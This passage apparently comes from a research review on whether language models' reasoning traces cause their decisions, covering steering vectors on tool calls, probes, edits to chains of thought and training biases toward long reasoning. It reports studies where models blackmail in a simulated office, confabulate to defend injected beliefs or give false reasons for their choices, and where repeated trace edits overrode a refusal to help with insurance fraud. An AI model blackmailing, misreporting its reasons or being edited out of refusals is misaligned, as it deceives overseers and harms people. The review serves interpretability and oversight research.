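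Models usually kept their original action when their deliberation became inflated. The paper reports that they flipped in 38–48% of such cases, but that range covers only suppression on When2Call. Across all settings, they flipped in 29 of 133 cases (22%). Of the 353 unchanged decisions, 239 came with a trace that read much like the original, so inflated deliberation was not the usual form of resistance.

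These labels are useful but rough. The judges knew which way the vector pushed and what the model finally did. In three cases, both chose "seamless divergence", a label that requires the action to change, although it hadn't. The probability that they would agree by chance is at least 1 in 6. Esakkiraja and colleagues give 1 in 36, which is the probability of both judges picking one particular category. Actual agreement was far higher, between 62% and 93%. When the judges disagreed about suppression in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, it was most often over whether a trace showed inflated deliberation or no real difference.

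The judges' definition of inflated deliberation also did not require them to confirm that the extra hedging and checking added no new information. If it did add information, the reasoning was not inflated.

When steering flips a model's decision and the trace supports the new one, the trace may have led the model to that decision, or the steering vector may have shaped the text and the decision separately. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to tell these apart by reading the steered traces. They tested five small non-reasoning models on four sets of two-choice questions, on subjects such as sports and social behaviour. Steering often flipped the answer. Sometimes the trace then supported the new answer with a false premise, such as a claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times the premises were true but the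 new answer didn't follow from them.

Cox and colleagues argue that the second pattern shows the model can reach an answer without relying on its written reasoning. This is reasonable, but their vector was still active when the model wrote the answer, so it may have influenced the choice of "A" or "B" directly. They acknowledge this and leave the obvious remedy, switching the vector off before the answer, to later work. The false premises are also hard to interpret, because once the model has written that Messi plays basketball, that sentence could well influence the answer, even though the vector caused the model to write it.

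Models show the same behavior when the intervention targets a belief instead of a decision. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) finds that reasoning models argue for false beliefs that a researcher has planted in them.

### Thinking did not protect the decision

Steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking on than off, even though thinking might be expected to help a model correct a bad push. At a steering strength of 12 on When2Call, suppression flipped 49% of decisions with thinking and 18% without, while injection flipped 62% and 29%. With 100 requests in each group, the margin of error on these differences is about 12 or 13 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

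But the vector acts on every token the model writes, so thinking gives it more tokens to act on. Even without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote about 340 tokens of reasoning per request on When2Call. Without thinking, the vector acts only on the reply. A fairer comparison would steer both modes equally, for example by steering only the prompt. Until someone makes that comparison, the results show that thinking didn't protect the decision from steering that continued throughout the reasoning, but not that reasoning makes a model easier to steer.

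Cox and colleagues also tried their method on one reasoning model and rarely flipped its answers with either the answer vector or a random one. They suggest the method may not have suited that model, but the result is a reason not to generalise from Qwen3-4B.

### Tool calls decided before any reasoning

With thinking off, the model must decide within its first few tokens whether to call a tool, so researchers can study the decision without a reasoning trace. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differed by a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. It begins a tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it will make one.

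They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions at one layer, at the last position of the prompt. Adding this vector at that position alone produced a tool call on every "discuss" request in the test set, and subtracting it removed the call from every "write" request. These perfect scores are partly due to selection, since the team kept only pairs where changing the verb had changed the first token.

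The vector worked less reliably in realistic conditions. Gong and colleagues applied it unchanged in the middle of simulated customer-service conversations, with 16 to 43 tools available and thousands of tokens of history. The vector removed 37% of the tool calls the model would have made and induced a call on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

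Steering towards a tool call worked better than steering away from one here, as it did in all four comparisons in Esakkiraja's table. Gong and colleagues found that the standard text around a request, especially the template showing how to format a call, strongly inclines the model towards calling a tool. On neutral coding requests, the model assigned a probability of 0.85 to making a call. That default may partly explain why calls are harder to remove than to add, though a test on coding requests can't establish it for every benchmark.

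A signal that a probe can read before a model starts reasoning might reflect the need for a tool rather than the decision to use one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool. Across six models, the probes achieved an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 before the model had written anything. The models still called tools they didn't need. The smallest model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, such as small sums and well-known facts.

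Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped only some of them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

The probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues predict the model's actual decision, which is the right target. But on many requests, the need for a tool and the decision to call one coincide. If a user asks for music and no available function can play it, a probe that detects only the mismatch between request and functions will also predict that the model won't call one. Testing the probe on requests where need and decision differ, such as easy sums for which the model calls a calculator anyway, would show which of the two it detects. A similar doubt applies to refusals, which *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found to be predictable at the first reasoning token.

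A decision can also become readable to a probe only very late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, compared decisions only within families of similar cases, so that a probe could not score well just by recognising the type of case. The probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, about the same as the 0.63 for a text-only classifier. At the end it was 0.98. The final probe may be detecting a decision already written in the text, but the nearly constant scores before it are good evidence that some action decisions form late, or at least stay hidden from a simple probe until then.

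### A longer trace and the same action

Two examples from Esakkiraja and colleagues show that a reader can tell little from hedging about whether steering changed the decision. In the first, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Qwen3-4B normally calls the right function after five sentences. Under suppression, it writes nearly three times as much, questions whether the function needs a state as well as a city, and asks the user for more details. In the second, a user asks about the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. The steered model writes 3.6 times as much and questions whether the function accepts states or only cities. It then cites the function's description, which gives Yosemite National Park as an example location, and makes the same call as it does without steering.

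The probe predicted a call with near certainty in both cases, and both traces contain many doubts about the format of a place name. The doubts changed the action only in the first case.

There are three plausible explanations for a trace like the one about Quintana Roo. First, the extra text may have preserved the decision, with the model reasoning its way back from an action the vector would otherwise have caused. Second, the text may be padding. The vector would have weakened the model's preference enough to trigger more checking but not enough to change the action, and the checks would have had no effect. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that lowering a model's internal confidence made it much more likely to write words like "Wait". Third, the vector may have disturbed the writing directly, so that the hedging is a side effect of strong steering and has little to do with tools.

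Padding and disturbance both imply that the text was idle, and they differ only in why the model wrote it. Four tests can help to separate the explanations:

| Test | The text held the decision | The text is padding | The vector disturbed the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force an answer early, with the vector on | Action flips, then returns as the text grows | Original action at every point | Original action, or erratic changes |
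| Move the trace into an unsteered model | Original action becomes more likely | No change | No change, and the hedging soon stops |
| Steer only the prompt | Trace still grows | Trace still grows | Trace returns to about its normal length |
| Steer with a random vector of the same size | Little growth | Little growth | Similar growth |

No single test is enough, because the first two show whether the text had an effect and the last two help show where it came from.

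### Forcing answers while the vector is on

This test works like the forced answers described earlier, but the vector stays on throughout, including while the model answers. If the researcher switches it off for the answer, the test instead measures how reasoning written under steering affects an unsteered model.

The runs without thinking approximate the first forced answer, which comes before any reasoning. On When2Call, suppression removed 18 of 100 calls without thinking and 49 with it, so 51 calls survived with thinking. If both modes used the same requests, at least 33 of those 51 would have survived without reasoning, because only 18 calls were removed in that mode. This suggests that most of these decisions did not need the reasoning, even though the traces behind surviving calls more than doubled in average length. However, turning thinking off changes the prompt slightly and may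 not match a forced answer exactly.

In the Quintana Roo trace, the model might make the call with no reasoning, lose confidence as it writes about cities and states, and regain it when it reaches the Yosemite example. Its forced answers would then go from a call to no call and back again. Removing the sentence about Yosemite would change the action, but removing the whole trace would not, because the sentence only removes a doubt that the earlier text raised, much like the expired voucher in the coat example. A single forced answer at the start would miss this, so the test needs to force answers at several points along the trace.

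Models sometimes recover from steering mid-answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 3.8% of cases, with phrases like "wait, that's not right", while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. When the team switched off 26 internal features that seemed to be involved, the rate of repeated attempts fell by a quarter. So some recoveries are real, and they depend partly on something inside the model that responds when the answer doesn't fit the question. But they are rare, and drifting off topic is much easier to spot in a text than a slightly weaker inclination to call a weather function.

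Reasoning text can also resist steering once it is written. *Beyond a Single Direction* finds that fixed reasoning text can keep a model refusing. This makes the first explanation credible in general, but any particular longer trace still has to be tested separately.

### Moving the steered trace into an unsteered model

In this test, the researcher copies the steered reasoning into a run without the steering vector and lets the model act. Any difference from an ordinary run then comes from the copied text.

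Like resampling, this test needs requests on which the model sometimes calls a tool and sometimes doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unsteered model calls the tool in 60 of 100 runs, and that giving it a steered trace that ended in a call raises this to 90. The text then makes a call more likely and could have kept the decision in place. If the rate stays near 60, the text probably has no effect. If it drops to 30, the hedges in the text make a call less likely, and the steered model must have made the call despite what it wrote.

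The last possibility would be easy to overlook because the final action stays the same. It would mean that the vector had changed the written reasoning without changing the action.

A researcher who transplants a reasoning trace should also cut it before the first sentence that states the action. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to copy the answer stated in it and largely ignore the steps. A transplanted trace that ends with "I'll call the function" is therefore likely to produce a call regardless of the reasoning before it. When the same model wrote its own reasoning, the steps did matter, and accuracy rose from 14% after the second step to 56% at the end.

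Another useful test is to have the unsteered model continue from the middle of the hedging. If it keeps hedging, the text already written is enough to sustain the doubts. If it reaches a conclusion within a sentence or two, the vector was probably driving them.

### Ruling out a push that is simply too large

A strong enough vector can make a model repeat itself even without a tool-related cause. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models along a direction connected with finishing their reasoning. Small pushes changed the length of the reasoning smoothly and barely affected accuracy. Beyond a certain strength, the models kept repeating the same steps, and the added length no longer reflected useful work.

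Not every vector lengthens a trace, though. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) steered a model with a direction that predicted problem difficulty, a random direction, and a direction at right angles to the first. At every strength tested, the reasoning stayed within 5% of its usual length. Disturbance depends on the direction and size of the push, so it is something to check in each experiment.

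Esakkiraja's unrelated vector flipped no decisions, which strongly supports the claim about flips. The extra text is harder to judge because the table of trace lengths covers only the tool-call vector. If the unrelated vector also doubled the length of the traces, much of the extra text would come from disturbing the model in general.

The push should also be a realistic size. A strength of 12 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vector it multiplies. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a better measure, scaling the vector until the push is as large as the difference between the model's activations on two versions of a prompt. For tool calls, the two versions could be a request that a tool can meet and the same request with that tool removed from the list. If the trace still doubles under a push of that size, an oversized vector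 is less likely to be the cause.

Extra reasoning can leave a model's answer unchanged even when the added text is coherent. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) describes a problem that a model normally solved in 17 steps. Steering against detours and changes of approach reduced this to 12 steps, and steering towards them increased it to 45. The model answered correctly each time. This is only one example, and the steering vector targeted the style of reasoning, so it didn't push the model towards a different answer.

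A large push can also break the model in a way that looks like a successful flip. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B in 50 simulated tasks where the model could ask the user for help or act on its own. One of the vectors was supposed to make the model bolder, but it mostly stopped it from calling any tool. Even at the best setting, the model called no tools in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. The scoring counted a run as "autonomous" if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that did nothing got full marks. Counting suppressed tool calls as flips carries the same risk, because a broken model also fails to call tools. Anyone counting such flips should check that the reply still makes sense.

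### Steering only the prompt

If the researcher applies the vector only while the model reads the prompt, the vector can't directly disturb the reasoning. It still has an indirect effect, because the model attends to the altered prompt activations as it writes, but the researcher adds nothing to the activations of the new tokens. The model also receives the same amount of steering with or without thinking, which makes the two conditions easier to compare.

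Yap compared the options using a vector for acting independently, all at the same strength:

| Where the vector acted | Questions to the user, per task | Other tool calls, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Prompt only | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Generated tokens only | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.12 | 2.10 |

Steering the prompt tokens clearly changed the behaviour, but steering only the generated tokens had no statistically significant effect. Yap concludes that the model's behaviour is settled while it processes the prompt. If this held for Qwen3-4B, steering at hundreds of extra tokens during its reasoning would matter little, and the higher flip rate with thinking would need another explanation.

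The evidence for such a general conclusion is weak. With 50 tasks, a fall from 1.04 questions to 0.74 could be chance or a modest real effect. Steering both parts led to nearly twice as many tool calls as steering the prompt alone, which suggests that steering during writing had some additional effect. Unlike those of a standard language model, most of this model's layers also carry information forward in a running summary, which might make the prompt unusually influential.

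Cox and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary models. Their vector acted only on tokens after the prompt, and it often flipped the answer. The two studies used different models, tasks and vectors, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do rule out a general rule about where steering has to act. Repeating the experiment of Esakkiraja and colleagues with the vector confined to the prompt would directly test where it has to act for their tool-call decisions. The single-position vector of Gong and colleagues shows that steering this narrow can change a tool call. With thinking switched on, the effect of a prompt-only vector would have to last through the whole trace to reach the action. Forcing answers at points along the trace would show whether the reasoning transmitted that effect, weakened it or left it unchanged.

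## Steering by editing the reasoning or giving instructions about it

Editing the reasoning trace changes only the words, so if the decision changes, the words caused it. If the decision stays the same, the result is harder to interpret.

Suppose a researcher stops the "Baby Shark" trace halfway, adds "Setting the volume will start the song" and lets the model continue, but the model still declines. It may have ignored the sentence, written "Wait, that function only changes the volume" and gone back to its earlier view, or followed the sentence for a while before making its original argument again. The added sentence affected the later reasoning in every case but the first.

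Forcing an answer right after the edit helps distinguish these cases. In an invented example, a model declines in 95 of 100 runs without the edit. With the edit, it declines in 60 of 100 runs if it must answer immediately, and in 94 if it can continue reasoning. The edit had a large effect, which the later reasoning reversed. Someone who saw only the 94 would wrongly conclude that neither the edit nor the later reasoning affected the decision.

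### The model's own sentences and borrowed ones

Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail in their simulated office, and whistleblowing in a similar scenario, by inserting sentences into the model's reasoning trace. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or alternatives, or suggested pausing or asking a question. The team wrote some by hand and took others from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. All three kinds are off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write them at that point. For an on-policy comparison, the team had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those that expressed the intended idea.

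The off-policy sentences had near-zero effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had larger effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some targets, though reductions that large were not typical. The results were similar whether the team inserted sentences at the five most influential positions or at random ones.

The team also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, roughly 20 words on each side, to see how the model reacted:

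| Scenario and source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Plan shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, other model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail, handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail, same model in another context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Blackmail, resampled on-policy | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing, other model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing, handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
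| Whistleblowing, same model in another context | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Whistleblowing, resampled on-policy | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the plan almost as often as on-policy ones, yet they barely changed the final outcome. The model can't have ignored most of them, and more likely followed many of them briefly before returning to its plan. If so, the outcome barely changed because the model corrected its reasoning, not because the reasoning had no effect on its decision. However, the table doesn't include traces without an insertion, so the model might have made some of these shifts anyway.

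Macar and colleagues think that off-policy sentences often seem out of place, so the model ignores or soon overwrites them. But the on-policy sentences may also differ in content, because selecting sentences by similarity of meaning ensures little more than a shared theme. A handwritten sentence might be only a general remark that blackmail raises ethical questions, while the model's own version might mention Kyle by name and include a proposal for a different email. To separate style from content, researchers could reword the model's own sentence in an unfamiliar style and insert that. If the reworded sentence still steered the model, its content would be the better explanation.

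### How models recover

Models can recover from much cruder edits on problems they are able to solve. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had already answered correctly. They cut each model's trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits and had the same model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

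Most models recovered on nearly all problems, whether the edit was a false mathematical fact, a string of random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The smallest model recovered least well, and early edits did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some reasoning.

The recovery is often visible in the text. When a passage about slavery appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the passage was irrelevant and returned to the problem. About 15% of sentences in unedited traces expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

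On the logic problems, the team tested whether doubt helps by adding the word "Wait" right after the edit. This raised the pass rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was the opening of an unrelated trace, placed at the 10% mark, but by only 0.6 to 3.2 points for the other six edits at that mark. "Wait" often changes nothing in an undisturbed trace, but it can change the answer when the reasoning has gone off course.

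A model can recover from an edit even if its original reasoning affected its answer. The models could already solve these problems, so they could solve them again after an edit. With a late edit, the untouched text before it may already contain the answer. The pass rate also depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that began it. QwQ-32B passed on 97% of problems when it continued traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model passed on 67% when it continued QwQ's.

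### What recovery costs in tokens

An edit can make the reasoning much longer without changing the answer. The medians and ranges below come from von Recum and colleagues' figures for each model, which compare the length of the trace after the edit, excluding the inserted text, with the length of the original trace.

| Edit | Median change in length | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% | 0% to +404% |
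| Wrong step | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| Random characters | +18% | +6% to +502% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | +35% | +21% to +441% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| Paraphrase of the reasoning so far | −37% | −62% to +331% |

Irrelevant prose makes the reasoning much longer, whereas a wrong step typically has little effect on its length. The average for the Wikipedia paragraph is 229%, well above the median, because two models wrote more than seven times their original length.

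One of those two, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model. Much of the extra text probably comes from the interruption rather than the content of the edit. Cutting the trace and letting the model resume with nothing changed would measure this. The lengths also seem to include runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they only approximate how much text a successful recovery takes.

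As with the longer traces under a steering vector, the extra reasoning may be padding or may be what kept the answer in place.

### Why paraphrasing is different

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although it keeps the meaning and should be one of the mildest. Only about 7% of sentences in the paraphrased reasoning expressed doubt, and when the model continued from it, the share stayed near 8%, half the normal rate. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing removes hedges and self-corrections, and that the model then continues in the same confident style and checks less.

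This fits the seven models whose traces shrank, but not the two whose traces grew by 238% and 331%. Because of those two, the average length across all nine models rose by 28%, although the paper describes paraphrasing as an edit that shortens reasoning.

The comparison with other edits is also uneven. Paraphrasing rewrote everything before the cut, while the other edits changed only one step, so the damage could come from how much text changed. Paraphrasing only the last step would be a fairer test. The team compared 100 paraphrases with their originals by hand to check that the meaning was preserved, which makes lost information a less likely explanation.

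### Extra steps and wrong numbers

Another way to test for padding is to add irrelevant steps to the reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish partial solutions to school mathematics problems. Adding irrelevant steps to these solutions lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average, and by at most six. With 100 problems per type of edit, most of the differences could be due to chance.

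The experiment shows that models tolerate irrelevant text beside a correct solution. It doesn't test whether their own repeated steps affect a decision, because the solutions came from the dataset and the models were not continuing their own traces. The paper's example also leaves the answer in the text. The problem asks for Rachel's age, and the padded solution gives it as 19 more than once, so a model could copy that number and ignore the rest.

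Wrong numbers reduced accuracy far more, at least in small models. An error in one intermediate equation cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was essentially unaffected. Some models continued with the error without mentioning it, while others labelled it a typo and recalculated.

Changing a single digit in the reasoning could mislead earlier reasoning models. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, had DeepSeek-R1 multiply two large numbers and then changed one digit of the product in its reasoning. When they gave R1 the question again with the altered reasoning, it redid the multiplication, reached the right partial sums and still wrote the altered product. On a few word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all adopted the altered digit.

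Cui and colleagues placed the altered reasoning in the prompt and labelled it as the model's "previous thought", so the models may have trusted it as information from the user. R1 fully resisted the altered reasoning on the word problems when the team made it start its reply by rejecting its earlier reasoning. The 2026 results suggest that larger models now catch many arithmetic errors, but those errors were in simple sums, where they are much easier to spot than a wrong digit in a 15-digit product.

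### Edits that control the decision

Some off-policy edits work very well. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that the model almost always included, such as Einstein, and the team inserted a thought into the trace with an instruction to leave that item out. One version gave a plausible reason, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The other gave hatred of humans as the reason.

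Without the inserted thought, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With it, the two Qwen3 models included the item in 7–14% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 included it in 44% of runs when the inserted reason was plausible and 26% when it was hateful. A model is very unlikely to write the hateful reason unprompted, so an edit can control a decision without resembling the model's own reasoning.

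When Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had left the item out, the models rarely gave the inserted reason. For the hateful version, they gave it in 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. This was a strict count, which included only replies that repeated the reason and presented it as the model's own. Even so, asking a model afterwards is a poor way to find out whether a passage influenced it.

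Another 2026 experiment compared three ways of editing reasoning in five settings, including blackmail. The first method added handwritten text at random points, about once every tenth of the trace. The second replaced phrases from a list, such as "I should refuse", with prepared text. The third made the model rewrite a passage until it contained none of the listed phrases. Random insertion worked best in most settings, and rewriting didn't work in any. These results seem at first to reverse what Macar and colleagues found.

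That experiment also includes a clear case of repair. A user asked for advice on insurance fraud, and the model began to refuse. The researchers replaced its refusal with a promise to help, but it reconsidered and refused anyway. When they replaced the second refusal as well, it complied. If they had stopped after the first edit, the decision would have seemed not to depend on the text.

### Why the results differ

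The two experiments use on-policy text for different purposes. Macar and colleagues selected sentences that introduced a new idea, such as a doubt about blackmail. The later experiment only rejected sentences containing words such as "leverage", so the model could still state the same plan in other words. The failure of rewriting therefore doesn't contradict the success of on-policy insertions.

The results for handwritten text conflict, most likely because of differences in how often the text was inserted. A model can recover from one inserted sentence by arguing against it. If similar sentences keep appearing, it has to do this each time, and it may have little reasoning left in which to recover from the last one. Repeated insertion also adds more text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of insertions from that of their total length.

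Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because five wrong steps in a row barely affected the strongest models on problems they could solve. On those problems, the model can check any inserted claim against the question. Edits should have more effect where the prompt leaves the decision open. For example, nothing in a request for five great scientists shows that leaving out Einstein is a mistake, and Kyle's emails don't determine how Alex must respond.

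Wording probably matters as well, because "No Einstein" states the decision outright, while a suggestion to pause leaves the model to work out what follows.

The evidence is mixed on whether an edit's position in the reasoning matters. Early text can influence everything the model writes later. That would explain why early edits did more damage in von Recum and colleagues' tests, and why one sentence about safety at the start of the reasoning more than halved Olmo's compliance with harmful requests. A number at the end of the reasoning can also have a large effect, because the model may copy it into the answer. But Macar and colleagues found little difference between influential and random positions.

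A researcher could separate these explanations by inserting the same sentence once or ten times, early or late, in the same model and scenario, and comparing its effect with that of the model's own version of the sentence. Without such a test, a single edit that leaves the decision unchanged is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the decision, because the result depends on the strength of the edit, as it does with a steering vector.

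### Whether models detect an edit

If a model can tell that someone has altered its reasoning, it may respond to the tampering instead of the content. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could detect such changes. They edited half of the traces, warned the models that someone might have altered their reasoning and asked them to answer yes or no to whether someone had.

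Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected by chance, and often not significantly so. On two of the three benchmarks, most results stayed near chance even when the second half of the trace was missing. Without the warning, the models never commented on that deletion or on having the whole trace replaced with another model's. They spotted edits to other models' reasoning about as well as edits to their own, which suggests that they look for general oddities and don't recognise their own style.

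The models found it even harder to locate the edit. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the team told the models that one step had changed and asked which one. Accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step, but ranged from 42.5% to 89.5% for an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest. In a separate yes-or-no test, the team replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, and accuracy fell below chance.

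A model can correct a false step without concluding that someone else wrote it, so these results are compatible with the frequent "Wait" after an edit. A trace that never mentions tampering may therefore still contain a repair. The poor detection helps editing experiments, because it makes models less likely to suspect a test and change their behaviour on purpose. Napa and colleagues could not test closed frontier models, because outsiders cannot insert reasoning into them. Those models may be better at noticing inserted reasoning.

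### Instructions about how to reason

Telling a model how to reason doesn't require access to its trace, but the model may not comply. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of problems with rules about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to work through a genetics question without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in its reasoning only 5% of the time.

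Models follow such rules far better in their final output than in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports compliance rates of 0.1% to 36.1% in the reasoning, with most models below 10%, and 37.8% to 69.3% in the output. In one trace, GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

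Chen and colleagues found that larger models complied more often with instructions about their reasoning, but that compliance fell with more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and harder problems. According to The Decoder, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut compliance more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by at most four percentage points.

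Length alone could explain part of the gap between reasoning and output. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of using a forbidden word at each place where the word would come naturally. It would comply in 73% of short answers with three such places (0.9³), but in only 12% of long traces with 20 (0.9²⁰). Scores are therefore easier to compare at a fixed length. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists a score of 0.3% for traces of 10,000 characters, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

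*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from OpenAI, presents this weakness as reassuring because a model that can't control its wording will find it harder to hide a bad intention from someone who reads its reasoning. Whether the reasoning drives the decision is a separate question. If the "Baby Shark" model were told to reason without the word "playback" and used it anyway, we would learn that it can't easily suppress the word, but it might decline just as often with no reasoning at all. If it did avoid the word, its decision could still depend on its reasoning, since it could make the same argument in other terms.

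An instruction about the content of the reasoning, such as telling the model to make the best case for calling the tool before it decides, comes closer to testing whether the reasoning causes the decision. If the decision stays the same, the result is informative only if the trace shows that the model followed the instruction. If the decision changes, the instruction may have affected it directly rather than through the reasoning. Where the text appears also matters. When Hao and colleagues moved one of their inserted thoughts from the model's reasoning to the user's message, the model treated leaving out the item as the user's wish, whereas it had previously treated the thought as its own. Inserting the reasoning into a run without the instruction, as in the hint experiments, would isolate the effect of the reasoning text.

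## Why models write tokens that change nothing

Instructions do little to change how a model reasons, so the length and recurring patterns of a trace probably come mostly from training. Reasoning models learn to write traces largely through reinforcement learning. The model answers a question many times, a program checks each final answer, and an update makes the tokens in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely. There are several ways this process can produce text that has no effect on the decision.

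### Dividing a penalty by the length of the answer

The best-understood cause is a piece of arithmetic in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method that DeepSeek applied to R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores answer *i* relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

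If four of eight answers are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. GRPO spreads this score over the answer's tokens, including the reasoning. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update, the answer contributes

(1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ,

where Lᵢ is its length in tokens and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token *t* divided by the old one. Each token therefore carries a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.002 per token over 500 tokens, but only 0.0002 over 5,000.

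*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias. Suppose a model has reached a wrong answer after 500 tokens and can either stop or write "Wait". If it stops, the update makes stopping less likely, with a weight of 0.002. If it writes "Wait" and reaches another wrong answer after 5,000 tokens in total, the update makes "Wait" less likely, with a weight of 0.0002. Over many updates, "Wait" becomes more likely relative to stopping, although neither choice led to a right answer.

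Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every answer, so all tokens in the two wrong answers get the same penalty. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers substantially shorter on test questions. The original formula therefore caused some, but not all, of the growth that people had taken for deeper reasoning.

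PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method, can have the same effect. Its formula contains no division by length, but Liu and colleagues found one in all five open-source implementations they checked. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when the loss, the quantity that training minimises, is averaged over an answer of T tokens. The reward arrives at the last token, and its influence shrinks by a factor λ with each step back. If R is now the reward minus what the model's value estimate predicted, the average loss is roughly proportional to

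−R / (T(1 − λ)).

With R = −1 and the common setting λ = 0.95, this is 0.04 for 500 tokens and 0.004 for 5,000, so a long wrong answer again does better than a short one. When R is positive, short answers do better.

Fatemi and colleagues also trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it always got wrong. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell. Better reasoning can't explain this, because every wrong answer received the same reward of −0.5.

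Fatemi and colleagues dispute Liu's account of GRPO because a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger divisor. The total penalty is 1 in both of the examples above. But training adjusts the probability of each token, and the choice between "Wait" and stopping depends on the weight at that token, so the objection doesn't seem to refute Liu's account. They propose another mechanism, in which penalising a wrong answer also lowers the probability of the token that ended it, making the model less likely to stop there. Both mechanisms could operate at once. Their PPO result also relies on averaging over the answer's length, since the formula wouldn't otherwise contain T.

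### Long answers that are right

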